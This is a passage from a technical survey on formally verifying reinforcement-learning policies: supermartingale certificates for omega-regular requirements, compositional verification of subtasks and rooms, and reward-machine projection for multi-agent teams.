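This holds at every step, and there are only countably many steps, so with probability 1 the count is finite at all of them at once. If such a run visits $G$ only finitely often, then after its last visit to $G$ the count includes every remaining visit to $R$, so the run visits $R$ only finitely often too. With probability 1, then, a desk that sends infinitely many requests also receives infinitely many parcels.

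Abate and colleagues derive the same result from a theorem by Robbins and Siegmund about non-negative random quantities that may sometimes rise. The theorem guarantees that, with probability 1, either the required falls have a finite total or the permitted rises have an infinite total. Here each visit to $R$ outside $G$ requires a fall of $\epsilon$, and each visit to $G$ permits a rise of $M$.

If the automaton has several pairs, each pair needs its own function. The automaton for the office manager's three requirements has four pairs, so a proof needs four functions, but they can share one invariant.

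Older rules proved "infinitely often" and "eventually forever" separately, which is not always enough. In an example from the 2024 paper, a process starts at 0 and tosses a coin to choose between counting through the positive whole numbers and counting through the negative odd ones. With probability 1, it either visits even numbers infinitely often or is eventually negative forever. Each alternative alone has probability one half, so neither older rule applies. For the pair where $R$ is the non-negative numbers and $G$ is the even numbers, a function that is 1 on odd numbers and 0 on even ones satisfies all the conditions.

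### When the average return time is infinite

Suppose the robot moves along an endless corridor, going one cell closer to its base or one cell further away, each with probability one half. This is the symmetric random walk on the half-line. The robot returns to its base with probability 1, but its expected return time is infinite. A ranking supermartingale would bound the expected return time by $W(s)/\epsilon$, so none exists, and the Streett conditions fail for the same reason.

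The distance $W(k) = k$ is still useful because its expected change is zero. By the barrier argument with $V = k/H$, a robot at cell $k$ reaches a distant cell $H$ before its base with probability at most $k/H$. It reaches one of the two with probability 1, because at any moment before then, its next $H$ moves all lead towards the base with probability at least $2^{-H}$. The probability of never returning is therefore at most $k/H$ for every $H$, so it is zero.

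*Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* uses a rule by McIver and colleagues that turns this into a general proof method. $W$ must not rise in expectation, and in every state outside the target it must have some chance of falling by some amount. Both the chance and the amount may shrink as $W$ grows, but they must stay positive. In the random walk, $W$ falls by 1 with probability one half.

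### What completeness adds

The Streett conditions can also fail on systems without randomness. *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification* (Kura and Unno, 2025) gives a short program for which they do. In robot terms, the first trip away from the base takes one step, the second two steps, and so on. The robot always comes back, but $W$ must fall by at least $\epsilon n$ during trip $n$ and may rise by only $M$ at each return, so after enough trips it would have to be negative. Kura and Unno remove the limit $M$, letting $W$ rise by any finite amount at a visit to $G$. They prove that a certificate then exists whenever the expected number of visits to $R$ before the next visit to $G$ is finite. These certificates still do not cover the symmetric random walk. Their most general certificates, which assign a probability distribution to each state instead of a number, do cover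 it, but they are hard to construct automatically.

*Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* achieves completeness with ordinary numbers by splitting the proof into parts. Its example is a casino that lends money, where a gambler plays with a fair coin while solvent and a slightly unfavourable one while in debt. The goal is to prove that every gambler is eventually in debt forever. If the coin used in debt wins with probability 0.45, a gambler who owes one dollar becomes solvent again with probability $0.45/0.55$, or about 0.82. A solvent gambler falls into debt with probability 1 and each time has at least an 18% chance of never recovering, so the probability of returning to solvency infinitely often is 0. Earlier certificates that assign a single number to each state cannot prove this, because the expected time for a solvent gambler to fall into debt is infinite.

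For a general pair $(R, G)$, the method looks for a region $J$, like debt in the casino, from which the probability of ever returning to $R$ stays below some fixed number less than 1. It must then show that a run from any state in $I$ reaches $G$ or $J$, or leaves $I$, with probability 1. Barrier functions prove the first condition, and a rule such as McIver's proves the second. A further barrier function bounds the probability of leaving $I$, so the method also works when the specification holds with probability below 1. In the storeroom example, $I$ contains every state except the one where the robot is wedged behind the door. A barrier function with the values 0.05 in the storeroom, 0 beyond the doorway and 1 behind the door proves that the robot stays in $I$ with probability at least 0.95. If it stays in $I$, it delivers forever, so the bound equals the exact probability. *Supermartingale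 Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) also separates safety and liveness to prove that a specification holds with at least a required probability.

The completeness theorem covers Markov chains with finitely or countably many states. If a requirement holds with probability 1, certificates of this form exist. If it holds with probability $p$, they can prove any bound below $p$. The decomposition also works for continuous states, such as positions and speeds, but it needs a complete termination rule that nobody has yet supplied. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* also leaves open how to find these certificates automatically. If a search fails on a chain the theorem covers, an engineer still can't tell whether the policy is wrong or the search was too weak, although a suitable certificate must exist if the policy is correct.

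### Finding a certificate

One approach fixes the form of the certificate in advance, for example $W(x) = \alpha x + \beta$, and leaves a solver to find the coefficients. The difficulty is that the conditions must hold for every $x$. If the system and the certificate are piecewise linear, a classical result called Farkas' lemma replaces "for every $x$" with finitely many equations and inequalities. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy used this method to search for certificates, invariants and controllers at the same time. These are some of their results:

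| Requirement | What the solver had to find | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Visit even numbers infinitely often, or eventually stay negative | certificate | 0.09 |
| Keep a random walk below 100 forever | certificate, invariant, controller | 1.09 |
| Eventually keep a room within 3 degrees of its target | certificate, invariant, controller | 4.11 |
| Keep the room below 310 kelvins; if it is cold infinitely often, it is hot infinitely often | certificate, invariant, controller | 28.58 |
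| The same, with the invariant and a safety override supplied | certificate, controller | 4.64 |

Every benchmark finished within 30 seconds, but each had only one numerical variable, and the certificates were linear. Polynomial certificates cover more systems, but the exact procedures for finding them are practical only for small problems.

A learner-verifier loop replaces the fixed formula with a neural network:

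1. The learner trains a network $W$ on sample states, with a penalty wherever a condition fails.
2. The verifier, a solver that has the equations of the model, searches the whole region for a state where a condition fails.
3. If it finds such a state, the learner adds it to the samples and trains again. If it proves that none exists, $W$ is a certificate.

The training does not have to be reliable, because the proof depends only on the verifier's last pass. But the loop may never end, even when a certificate exists. Abate describes versions that train the controller and the certificate together. The successful docking proof mentioned earlier also did this, for a spacecraft whose state is two positions and two velocities.

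*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) lists neural methods for termination, reachability, stability and reaching a goal while avoiding danger. It reports that no data-driven method yet produces supermartingale certificates for omega-regular properties in general.

### Value functions as certificates

Their own proposal uses the value function $V^\pi(s)$, the expected discounted reward from state $s$, which reinforcement learning already estimates. If the only reward is at the base, the value rises as the robot approaches because the reward is discounted less. Subtracting the value from its maximum therefore gives a quantity that falls on the way to the base, as a certificate should.

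The first of two reward designs pays 1 in each state of a set $U$ and 0 elsewhere. $U$ contains all of $G$, together with the states from which the run will never again enter $R$ or $G$. The certificate is

$$W(s) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - V^\pi(s).$$

The theorem shows that $W$ is a Streett supermartingale under three assumptions. A supporting invariant must exist, the policy must reach $U$ with probability 1 from every state in it, and the expected time to reach $U$ must be at most some constant $H$ from every state of the invariant that is in $R$ but not in $G$. In those states, $W$ then falls by at least $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{H-1}$ in expectation.

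The robot that approaches its base with probability 0.8 per step shows why the common bound matters. If it stays at the base once it arrives and $\gamma = 0.9$, its value from $k$ cells away is about $10 \times 0.878^k$, and the expected fall in $W$ is one ninth of that. The fall is 0.98 at one cell, 0.08 at 20 cells and 0.0000025 at 100 cells. On an infinite corridor the fall has no positive lower bound, so this $W$ fails, although the distance to the base works. On a finite corridor, the value function works too.

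The first design requires an engineer to know which states can never lead back to $R$ or $G$. This means already understanding the policy's long-run behaviour, which *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* calls generally unrealistic. The problem doesn't arise for requirements of the form "visit $G$ infinitely often", because $R$ then contains every state and the reward is just 1 in $G$. Policies trained with limit-deterministic Büchi automata fall under this case.

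The second design pays $r_G$ in $G$, charges a penalty $r_R$ in states of $R$ outside $G$, and applies the discount $\gamma$ only in these two kinds of state. It assumes a supporting invariant and a number $H$ such that, from every state in it, the expected number of visits to $R$ before the next visit to $G$ is at most $H$. The reward must also be large enough compared with the penalty:

$$\frac{r_G}{r_R} \ge \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{1}{\gamma^{H+1}} - 1\right).$$

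The certificate is now $r_G/(1-\gamma) - V^\pi(s)$. For $H = 7$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the ratio must be at least 8.4. The reward refers only to the specification, but $H$ depends on the policy and the environment, so an engineer has to estimate it or choose a generous ratio.

Abate, Contro and colleagues tested both designs on a slippery 20 × 20 grid, where each move went in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and to each side with probability 1/6. Their eight specifications covered every class of the Manna–Pnueli hierarchy, with automata of two to seven states and one or two Streett pairs. For each specification, they took one policy that satisfied it with probability 1 and one that did not, calculated the exact value functions by solving linear equations, and checked the certificate conditions in every state of the invariant. All eight satisfying policies produced valid certificates,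 and none of the others did. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, independently gave satisfaction probabilities of 1 for the satisfying policies and between 0.02 and 0.83 for the others.

These tests confirm the theorems, but a model checker can already settle every case on a finite grid with known probabilities. The method would be more valuable for continuous states, where a neural network must learn the value function from samples. The paper leaves that case to future work, along with the effect of estimation errors. If every estimated value is off by at most $e$, the calculated fall in $W$ can be off by $2e$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $e$ must therefore stay below about 0.04 at 20 cells and about one millionth at 100 cells, on a scale from 0 to 10. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.99 increases the fall at 100 cells to about 0.29, on a scale from 0 to 100.

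States outside both $R$ and $G$ are harder to handle. Under the second design, the expected value of the exact $W$ stays the same there, so the condition holds with no margin and a tiny error can break it. The same happens under the first design once a run can never return to $R$ or $G$.

An engineer who has trained a value function does not need to verify the theorem's assumptions. If the resulting $W$ passes the certificate check in every state of a valid supporting invariant, the guarantee holds regardless of how $W$ was obtained. The paper does not address how to find such an invariant.

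### Unknown dynamics and larger systems

Certificates do not always need an exact model, although the usual objection is that they do and that they do not scale. Their conditions refer to expected values, which depend on the transition probabilities, but they often hold for a whole range of probabilities. If the robot approaches its base with some probability $p$ instead of 0.8, the expected distance falls by $p$ per step, so the distance remains a certificate for every fixed positive $p$.

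Numerical bounds are more sensitive to the assumed probabilities. The barrier function $0.25^k$ relies on the robot slipping towards the stairs with probability 0.2. If the true probability is 0.25, the barrier condition fails, and the risk of a fall from five cells away is 0.4% rather than 0.1%. If the probability is known only to be at most 0.25, $V(k) = (1/3)^k$ satisfies the condition for every value up to that limit. It proves the 0.4% bound even if the probability varies from step to step.

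A certificate therefore needs a trustworthy range for the dynamics, which reinforcement learning often lacks. The verifier in a learner-verifier loop can't search for violations without a model, and no fixed number of samples can rule out a sufficiently rare event, as the one-in-a-million fall showed.

The objection about scale is stronger. A certificate can be tiny even when there are infinitely many states, as $W = k$ is, and it avoids grids whose size multiplies with every added variable, but someone still has to find and check it. When both the policy and the certificate are neural networks, the solver has to analyze them together, which makes the exponential worst case described earlier harder to avoid. The proofs described here cover systems with one to four numerical variables, or a grid of 400 cells, while a robot with a camera has thousands of inputs. Engineers may still be able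 to verify a large task if they can divide it into parts small enough to certify separately.

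## Splitting a task into subtasks that can be verified separately

A delivery through five rooms may take 500 steps, while the spacecraft docking analysis described earlier covered 120. The sets of states that such an analysis computes tend to grow at every step. The product MDP also grows with every stage the automaton has to remember, and a certificate for the whole route has to work in every room. Dividing the route at the doors gives five shorter problems, but the five proofs combine into a proof for the whole delivery only if each one establishes the starting conditions that the next one assumes. Suppose one policy is proven to bring the robot to the mailroom door, and another is proven to take it from there to desk A if it starts at rest. If the robot arrives at the door at full speed, the second proof does not apply.

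### The interface between subtasks

Engineers usually prevent such mismatches with interfaces, which state what a component needs and what it delivers. Neary, Verginis and colleagues defined interfaces for learned policies in *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022). Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, added a full proof, agents that see only images, and the reuse of trained policies in new tasks. Each subtask $c$ has its own subsystem, which consists of four parts:

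- an entry set $I_c$, the states in which the subsystem may start;
- an exit set $F_c$, the states it has to reach;
- a time limit $T_c$, the number of steps it has for this;
- a policy $\pi_c$, which it learns.

The subtask specification adds a probability $p_c$ and requires

$$\Pr{}^{\pi_c}_{s}\big(\text{reach } F_c \text{ within } T_c \text{ steps}\big) \;\ge\; p_c \qquad \text{for every } s \in I_c.$$

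A fall counts as a failure because a robot that has fallen can't reach the exit. The engineer chooses the entry set, exit set and time limit before training, and any learning algorithm can supply the policy. In one experiment, the agent rolls a ball through a labyrinth. An exit set there contains the states in which the ball is within 0.5 metres of a given point and moving at no more than 0.5 metres per second. The speed limit prevents the mismatch at the mailroom door.

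The subsystems must also be composable, meaning that for any two subsystems $c$ and $d$, either every exit state of $c$ is an entry state of $d$, or none is. If only some squares of a doorway were valid entry states for the next room, knowing that the robot had reached the doorway would not be enough to tell whether the next policy could start.

### The high-level model and its theorem

Composability allows a much smaller model to replace the environment. The model's states are groups of environment states in which the same subsystems can start, and its actions are the subsystems. Subsystem $c$ has probability $p_c$ of leading to the group that contains its exit states and probability $1-p_c$ of leading to a permanent failure state. This high-level model is a parametric MDP, meaning that its transition probabilities contain variables. A policy for it, called a meta-policy, chooses which subsystem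 to run next.

The main theorem of Neary and colleagues states that if every subsystem meets its subtask specification, then for every meta-policy $\mu$,

$$\Pr{}^{\mu}(\text{reach the target in the environment}) \;\ge\; \Pr{}^{\mu}(\text{reach the goal in the high-level model}).$$

The proof is by induction along each sequence of subsystems that leads to the goal. In the model, the probability of a sequence is the product of the values $p_c$ and the probabilities of the meta-policy's choices. In the environment, many runs carry out the same sequence. Suppose the runs that complete the first few subtasks have at least the total probability that the model gives. Each of these runs is then in an entry state of the next subsystem, which succeeds with probability at least $p_c$ from every entry state, so the inequality still holds after the next subtask. No run follows two different sequences,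 so the probabilities of the sequences can be added.

This argument doesn't require success in one room to be independent of success in the next. The robot may leave the corridor in a position that makes the mailroom harder to cross, but $p_c$ is already a lower bound on the probability of success from the worst position in the entry set.

### What 0.95 overall requires of each part

If $n$ subtasks run in sequence, each with success probability $p$, the high-level model gives a success probability of $p^n$ for the whole task. Reaching at least 0.95 therefore requires $p \ge 0.95^{1/n}$. The last two columns show how many test runs without a failure would establish this bound on $p$ with 95% confidence, assuming each subtask has only one entry state.

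| Subtasks | Required success of each | Allowed failure of each | Runs per subtask | Runs in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9500 | 5.00% | 59 | 59 |
| 5 | 0.9898 | 1.02% | 293 | 1,465 |
| 20 | 0.9974 | 0.26% | 1,169 | 23,380 |

With 20 subtasks, rounding each subtask's requirement down to 0.997 would reduce the overall guarantee to 0.942. The allowed failure rate per subtask shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, so the total number of runs grows with $n^2$. More runs are needed if the 95% confidence must apply to all the conclusions jointly.

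Splitting the task is therefore an inefficient way to test a single finished system. Fifty-nine complete deliveries through five rooms establish the same 0.95 with only 295 room crossings. Interfaces are more useful when a method can prove something about one room but not about five, when the policies will be reused in other buildings, or when an engineer needs to know which policy to retrain.

### Assigning the probabilities and retraining

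The subtasks don't need equal probabilities, and some may not be needed at all. Neary and colleagues look for the smallest requirements that would still be enough:

$$\min \sum_c p_c \qquad \text{such that some meta-policy reaches the goal with probability at least } 0.95.$$

The solver's variables include $x(s,c)$, the expected number of times that subsystem $c$ starts in high-level state $s$. For every state except the goal and the failure state, the expected number of starts must equal the expected number of arrivals:

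$$\sum_{c} x(s,c) \;=\; \mathbb{1}[s = s_{\text{start}}] + \sum_{(s',c') \to s} x(s',c')\,p_{c'}.$$

The expected number of arrivals at the goal must be at least 0.95. The constraints multiply one unknown by another, so the problem is bilinear and harder to solve than a linear program, but a commercial solver could find the best solution for the paper's models. The meta-policy then chooses each subsystem with probability proportional to $x(s,c)$.

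On a single route, the smallest sum comes from equal probabilities. If there are several routes, the subsystems off the chosen route get a requirement of 0, so the sum favours the route with the fewest subtasks. Four subtasks in sequence need a total of about 3.95 and five need about 4.95. At first, the optimisation has no information about which rooms are difficult, and a training loop supplies it:

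1. Solve the optimisation problem for the values $p_c$.
2. Choose a subsystem, for example the one furthest below its required probability, and train it for a fixed number of steps.
3. Estimate its success probability from test runs. In later rounds, $p_c$ may not be lower than this estimate, since the policy already achieves it.
4. If the subsystem has used up its training budget, $p_c$ may not be higher than the estimate either.
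5. Repeat until the predicted success of the whole system reaches 0.95 or the constraints have no solution.

If the constraints have no solution, this shows only that these policies were not good enough after this much training. Dividing the task differently or training for longer might still work.

### The labyrinth experiments

The main experiment uses a labyrinth on a grid with 1,600 states. Some rooms contain lava, and each action has a 10% chance of producing the effect of a different action. The agent has to reach the goal with probability at least 0.95. Each of the 12 subsystems has a budget of 500,000 steps, a training round takes 50,000 steps, and each estimate uses 300 test runs.

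The optimisation first selected the shortest route, which uses four subsystems. One of them had to cross a lava room with probability 0.97, but its policy reached only 0.88 before the budget ran out, so after 800,000 training steps in total the loop switched to a detour without lava. The detour has five subsystems, each required to succeed with probability 0.99, and $0.99^5$ is 0.951. Training succeeded after about 1.5 million steps, or 25 minutes on a laptop.

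A single agent trained on the whole task needed about 30 million steps. Neary and colleagues point out that this comparison isn't fair, because the subsystems start with information about the doors that the single agent lacks. In the version with the rolling ball, the divided system met the requirement after 450,000 steps, while a single agent still hadn't met it after 13 million. In another version, the agent saw only small images of its surroundings. Its policy for the lava room reached 0.94, the model predicted 0.91 for the whole route, and the loop again switched to the detour.

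They also built four labyrinths from the same six rooms and trained on them one after another. The first three needed 150,000, 100,000 and 350,000 training steps. The fourth needed none, because the existing policies and their estimated probabilities were enough to predict that the system would meet the requirement there. Reusing policies this way requires each room to behave the same wherever it appears, so the policies observed their position relative to the start of their own subtask rather than the start of the labyrinth.

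### Average success and worst-case success

The theorem requires success with probability $p_c$ from every entry state, but the experiments measured average success over entry states chosen uniformly at random. This average can be much higher than the probability of success from the worst entry state. Suppose a doorway has 20 squares, and the next policy always succeeds from 19 of them and always fails from the twentieth. Its average success is 0.95. If the previous policy always leaves the robot on the twentieth square, the high-level model predicts a success probability of 0.95, but the system never succeeds.

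The limited number of runs adds a further error, which the training loop can make worse. A policy whose true success rate has settled at 0.98 scores at least 0.99 in about 15% of tests with 300 runs. Over ten rounds of training, the most that the budget allows, it has about an 80% chance of scoring at least 0.99 at least once. The loop does not need to train or test a subsystem again after it passes, so the overestimate remains. Five subsystems with a true rate of 0.98 would reach the goal with probability 0.90. Testing the final policies again on new runs would remove this bias, but not the difference between the average and the worst case.

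Neary and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of the lower bound are rough, particularly for the rolling ball, where each entry set contains infinitely many states. In the grid labyrinth, the predicted success rates closely matched those measured for the whole system, so the average there was probably not far from the worst case. However, this evidence comes from testing and applies only to the combinations they tested.

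If an engineer has a finite model of a small room, a better method is to solve the equations used earlier for the storeroom. They give the exact success probability from every entry state, and the smallest of these is a valid $p_c$. If there is a time limit, a step counter is added to the state. Another approach is needed for rooms without such a model or with continuous states.

### Planning over a graph drawn from the specification

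*Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm called DiRL. It uses averages too, but over the states in which the agent actually arrives. It also derives the subtasks from the specification, so an engineer doesn't have to list them.

The specification language, SPECTRL, has four constructions: achieve a condition, satisfy a specification while ensuring that a condition holds throughout, satisfy two specifications in order, and satisfy one or the other. In one of the paper's examples, an agent must go to the top-left or the bottom-right room and then to the top-right room, while avoiding an obstacle. *DiRL* turns a specification into an abstract graph, in which each vertex stands for a region of the state space and each edge for the subtask of getting safely from one region to the next. The graph has no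 cycles, its number of vertices grows in proportion to the length of the specification, and a run satisfies the specification exactly when it follows some path to a final vertex.

The graph doesn't show which subtasks are possible in the environment. In the example, there is no direct way from the bottom-right room to the top-right one, and this can only be discovered by training. The algorithm gives each edge $e$ the weight $-\log P(e)$, where $P(e)$ is the success probability of the policy trained for it. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the path with the lowest total weight has the highest product of success probabilities. A path with success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9 has a total weight of 0.21 and is better than one with 0.95 and 0.8, which has a total weight of 0.27.

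The search uses Dijkstra's algorithm, which processes the vertices in order of their distance from the start. When it reaches a vertex, *DiRL* runs the policies on the best path found so far and records the states in which they arrive. It then trains the policies for the outgoing edges from those states. It never trains policies for parts of the graph that the search doesn't reach. For a path $\rho$ with edges $e_1, \dots, e_k$, the resulting guarantee is

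$$\Pr(\text{specification}) \;\ge\; e^{-\text{cost}(\rho)} \;=\; P(e_1)\,P(e_2)\cdots P(e_k).$$

Here each factor is the probability of completing a subtask, given that the agent has completed the earlier ones with these particular policies. Multiplying these probabilities is correct without any worst-case assumption. In the doorway example, *DiRL* would train and test the next policy on the twentieth square, which would reveal the problem.

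These probabilities are harder to reuse. If an engineer retrains the corridor policy, the robot may arrive in different states, and the measured success of every later policy on the path is then out of date. The bound also holds only for the true probabilities, but the algorithm estimates them from samples and gives no confidence level for their product. The algorithm may also not return the best path, because it trains each policy from the arrival states of only one path. Another path might reach the same region less often but in better positions.

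Jothimurugan and colleagues tested *DiRL* in a building with 16 rooms and five specifications of increasing length. None of the earlier methods they tried, including QRM and a hierarchical method based on reward machines, scaled beyond the second specification. *DiRL* learned good policies for all five, and the number of samples it needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges in the graph. It also worked on a task with 25 state variables, in which a simulated robot arm had to pick up a block and move it to a given position. The algorithm assumes that training can restart from any state the agent has already visited, which is easy in a simulator but usually not with a physical robot.

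### Rooms, latent models and reactive synthesis

Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2025), in *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*, start from a map that shows which rooms in a building are connected. What happens inside each room is unknown and accessible only through a simulator. For each room and each door, the agent learns a policy for leaving through that door without entering a bad state. An algorithm then uses reactive synthesis to compute a planner that chooses a door in each room.

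For this computation, the algorithm has to know how well each policy works. The training procedure therefore also learns a latent model of the room, a small finite MDP together with a neural network that assigns each real state to one of the MDP's states. The policy sees only the latent state, so standard methods can calculate its value in the latent model. The quality of the model depends on its transition loss $L$, which measures how far its predictions of the next latent state differ from what happens in the room. It is an average over the states the policy visits, where 0 means perfect agreement and 1 complete disagreement. If $V$ is the policy's value in the real room and $\bar V$ its value in the latent model, then

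$$|V - \bar V| \;\le\; \frac{L \times (\text{average episode length})}{1-\gamma}.$$

About 15,000 simulated transitions are enough to give an upper bound on $L$ within 0.01 of its estimate, with 95% confidence. The values are discounted, so reaching the exit after $i$ steps has value $\gamma^i$. Discounted values multiply along a route as probabilities do, because $\gamma^i \cdot \gamma^j = \gamma^{i+j}$.

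The planner has to track which door the robot last came through, because a robot that enters from the left may have to avoid a danger that one entering from below never meets. It doesn't need to track anything else, so the planning model has one state for each direction in which the robot can pass through a door, plus a failure state, however large the rooms are.

Multiplying averages is valid in this framework because the state in which the robot enters a room is assumed to be random, with a distribution that depends only on the door and not on how the robot crossed the previous room. This assumption may be inaccurate if an opponent has chased the robot to the door. The latent models raise a related difficulty, because training starts from one distribution of entry states and the finished system produces another. Delgrange and colleagues prove that the guarantees for the separate rooms carry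 over, with an unspecified constant factor, if training covers all the states that the complete system visits and the error in modelling the entrances is included. An earlier version, *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024), gives an explicit factor for a special case. This factor is the largest ratio between the entry probabilities in training and in use, raised to the power of the number of states. With a ratio of only 1.1 and 100 states, it is about 14,000.

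The experiments use a grid world with moving opponents and a map for the video game *Doom*, where the agent sees the screen. Four policies, one for each direction, served all the rooms of an environment. These are some of the results, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and averages over 30 runs:

| Environment | Rooms | Opponents at start | Success rate | Predicted value | Measured value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
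| Grid, 1 life | 9 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid, 3 lives | 9 | 11 | 0.70 | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid, 7 lives | 49 | 47 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.000006 |
| *Doom* | 8 | 8 | 0.89 | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| *Doom* | 8 | 14 | 0.78 | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| *Doom* | 8 | 20 | 0.39 | 0.087 | 0.069 |

The predictions for *Doom* are close to the measurements, but the prediction for the grid world with three lives is more than 40 times too high. This difference would not have been visible from the formal bound. The bounds on $L$ range from 0.32 to 0.48 in *Doom* and from 0.48 to 0.78 in the grid world. With $\gamma = 0.99$, even the smallest of these allows an error of at least 32 in a value that always lies between 0 and 1. To guarantee an error below 0.1 for episodes of 100 steps, $L$ would have to be below 0.00001. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing at these loss values, and the support for the predicted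 values comes from the test runs.

### A certificate for each edge

*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) presents CLAPS, which also divides a SPECTRL specification into a graph of subtasks but proves bounds on their success probabilities instead of estimating them. For each edge of the graph it uses, CLAPS trains a policy together with a reach-avoid supermartingale, a certificate introduced in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022). The certificate combines the barrier and ranking functions described earlier and gives a lower bound on the probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state.

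If the certificate covers the whole region at the start of an edge, the bound holds from every state in that region. CLAPS can then multiply the bounds along a path without the problem of the twentieth square. Its proof also establishes a strictly higher probability from the same certificate than earlier work did. Tighter bounds matter more on longer paths because the slack compounds. If five policies each succeed with probability 0.99 but their certificates prove only 0.95, the proven probability for the whole task is 0.77, whereas exact bounds would give 0.95.

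CLAPS produced meaningful guarantees for complete tasks in a version of the nine-room environment with random disturbances, where the agent moves in two dimensions. It may not return a policy, and its bounds may be well below the true probabilities. As Delgrange and colleagues note, it also requires knowledge of the transition probabilities, while their own method needs only a simulator. An engineer with only a simulator therefore can't use CLAPS, and using the latent models instead may give a bound too loose to be useful.

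### Refining a specification

When training fails, an engineer can change the requirements on the subtasks or the way the task is divided. Neary and colleagues' loop changes only the required probabilities. Each new set of probabilities must still give the high-level model a success probability of at least 0.95. By their theorem, policies that meet the new subtask specifications also meet the original requirement.

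Changing the logical specification needs more care. A specification $\varphi'$ implies $\varphi$ if every trace that satisfies $\varphi'$ also satisfies $\varphi$. Every policy is then at least as likely to satisfy $\varphi$ as $\varphi'$, so a proof for $\varphi'$ is also a proof for $\varphi$. For example, "reach the mailroom, then reach desk A" implies "reach desk A", and the intermediate goal may make learning easier. Shrinking the target region or enlarging the forbidden region also preserves the implication. Enlarging the target region generally does not, even if it makes the training curves look much better. Adding an "or" branch preserves the implication only if that branch itself implies the original specification.

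A failure to satisfy the refined version doesn't show that the original is impossible. If the refined version makes the mailroom an intermediate goal, and the mailroom is locked on 10% of days, no policy can satisfy it with probability above 0.9, although a direct route to desk A may succeed with probability 0.99. Moving an interface can also shift difficulty from one subtask to another. If the robot has to pass through the middle third of a doorway, the next policy has fewer entry states to handle, but the previous policy has to steer more accurately.

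### Tasks that never end

All four designs are built for tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal. *DiRL* and CLAPS use SPECTRL, in which a finite part of a run is always enough to confirm success, and their graphs have no cycles. The planner of Delgrange and colleagues must reach a target room. Neary and colleagues also require a target, but they point out that reachability in a product MDP can express temporal logic. For "deliver again and again", the target would have to be a set of states from which deliveries are certain to continue, and this certainty would still have to be proved.

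If every delivery succeeds with probability 0.99 and any failure is final, the robot is certain to fail eventually. To prove endless deliveries with positive probability by repeating subtasks with fixed probability bounds, the engineer needs subtasks that succeed with probability 1 or failures from which the robot can recover. In the high-level model of Neary and colleagues, every failure leads to a state that the robot can never leave. This is right for a fall but too pessimistic when the robot has only run out of time in a safe place, where another policy could take over.

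The time limit is a further obstacle, because a robot whose wheels can slip at every step is never certain to meet a deadline. One could therefore split an endless task, using ordinary subtasks for the beginning and a different kind of proof for the part that repeats. In the storeroom example, a subtask specification can cover the doorway, and a Streett supermartingale can prove that the circling robot serves both desks forever with probability 1, if the supermartingale's conditions hold from every state in which the robot may leave the doorway. With a long time limit for the doorway, the two together give a lower bound on the probability of endless deliveries just below the exact value of 0.95.

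## Splitting a team's task among agents

Several robots can also work on a shared task at the same time. We could treat the whole team as a single agent, but the number of states and actions grows exponentially with the number of robots. Ten robots on a floor of 30 squares have about 590 trillion possible arrangements, and with five actions each they have almost ten million joint actions. Such an agent would also need a central controller that receives information from every robot at every step. If the robots instead learn separately at the same time, each one's environment keeps changing as its teammates learn. We want subtasks that each robot can learn alone, and a proof that the team completes its task if every robot completes its subtask.

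### Projecting a team reward machine

*Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Neary, Xu and colleagues, 2020) starts from one reward machine for the whole team, which gives a reward of 1 when the team finishes. In the paper's example, coloured barriers block three robots, and pressing a button opens the barrier of the same colour. Robot 1 presses the yellow button, which lets robot 2 reach the green one. Pressing green lets robot 3 join robot 2 at the red button, which works only if both stand on it. Robot 1 can then reach the goal. The team machine tracks this progress with eight states.

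Each robot gets a local event set $\Sigma_i$, which contains the events it can observe or hear about. Robot 1's set contains "yellow", "red" and "goal". It leaves out the green button and the news that one robot is already waiting on red, because robot 1 can do its part without them. The projection of the team machine onto $\Sigma_i$ is the machine that remains when we ignore all other events:

1. Merge any two states if an event outside $\Sigma_i$ leads from one to the other.
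2. If two merged states have transitions on the same event in $\Sigma_i$, merge the states to which those transitions lead. Repeat until nothing changes.
3. Keep the transitions on events in $\Sigma_i$. A merged state is final if it contains a final state of the team machine.

For robot 1, the five states between the yellow and the red button merge into one. Its machine has four states: yellow not yet pressed, waiting for red, free to go, and finished. The merging algorithm that Neary and colleagues cite takes time that grows with the seventh power of the number of states, so the team machine has to be small.

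### When the parts recombine

To check whether the projections still describe the original task, we run them in parallel composition. An event can occur only if every machine whose event set contains it has a transition for it. When the event occurs, those machines all move and the others stay where they are. The composition is in a final state when every machine is in a final state.

The test is whether this composition is bisimilar to the team machine. Two machines are bisimilar if there is a way of pairing their states, which *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* (2025) defines by these conditions:

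- The two initial states form a pair.
- In every pair, both states are final or neither is.
- If an event moves either machine of a pair, it also moves the other, and the two new states form a pair again.

If the condition holds, a sequence of events completes the team task exactly when each robot's view of that sequence completes that robot's subtask. A program can check the condition before training starts.

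The condition can fail even for a task with two events. Suppose robot 1 must lay a ramp over a step (event $r$) before robot 2 crosses it with a trolley (event $c$). The team machine is

$$u_0 \xrightarrow{\;r\;} u_1 \xrightarrow{\;c\;} u_2.$$

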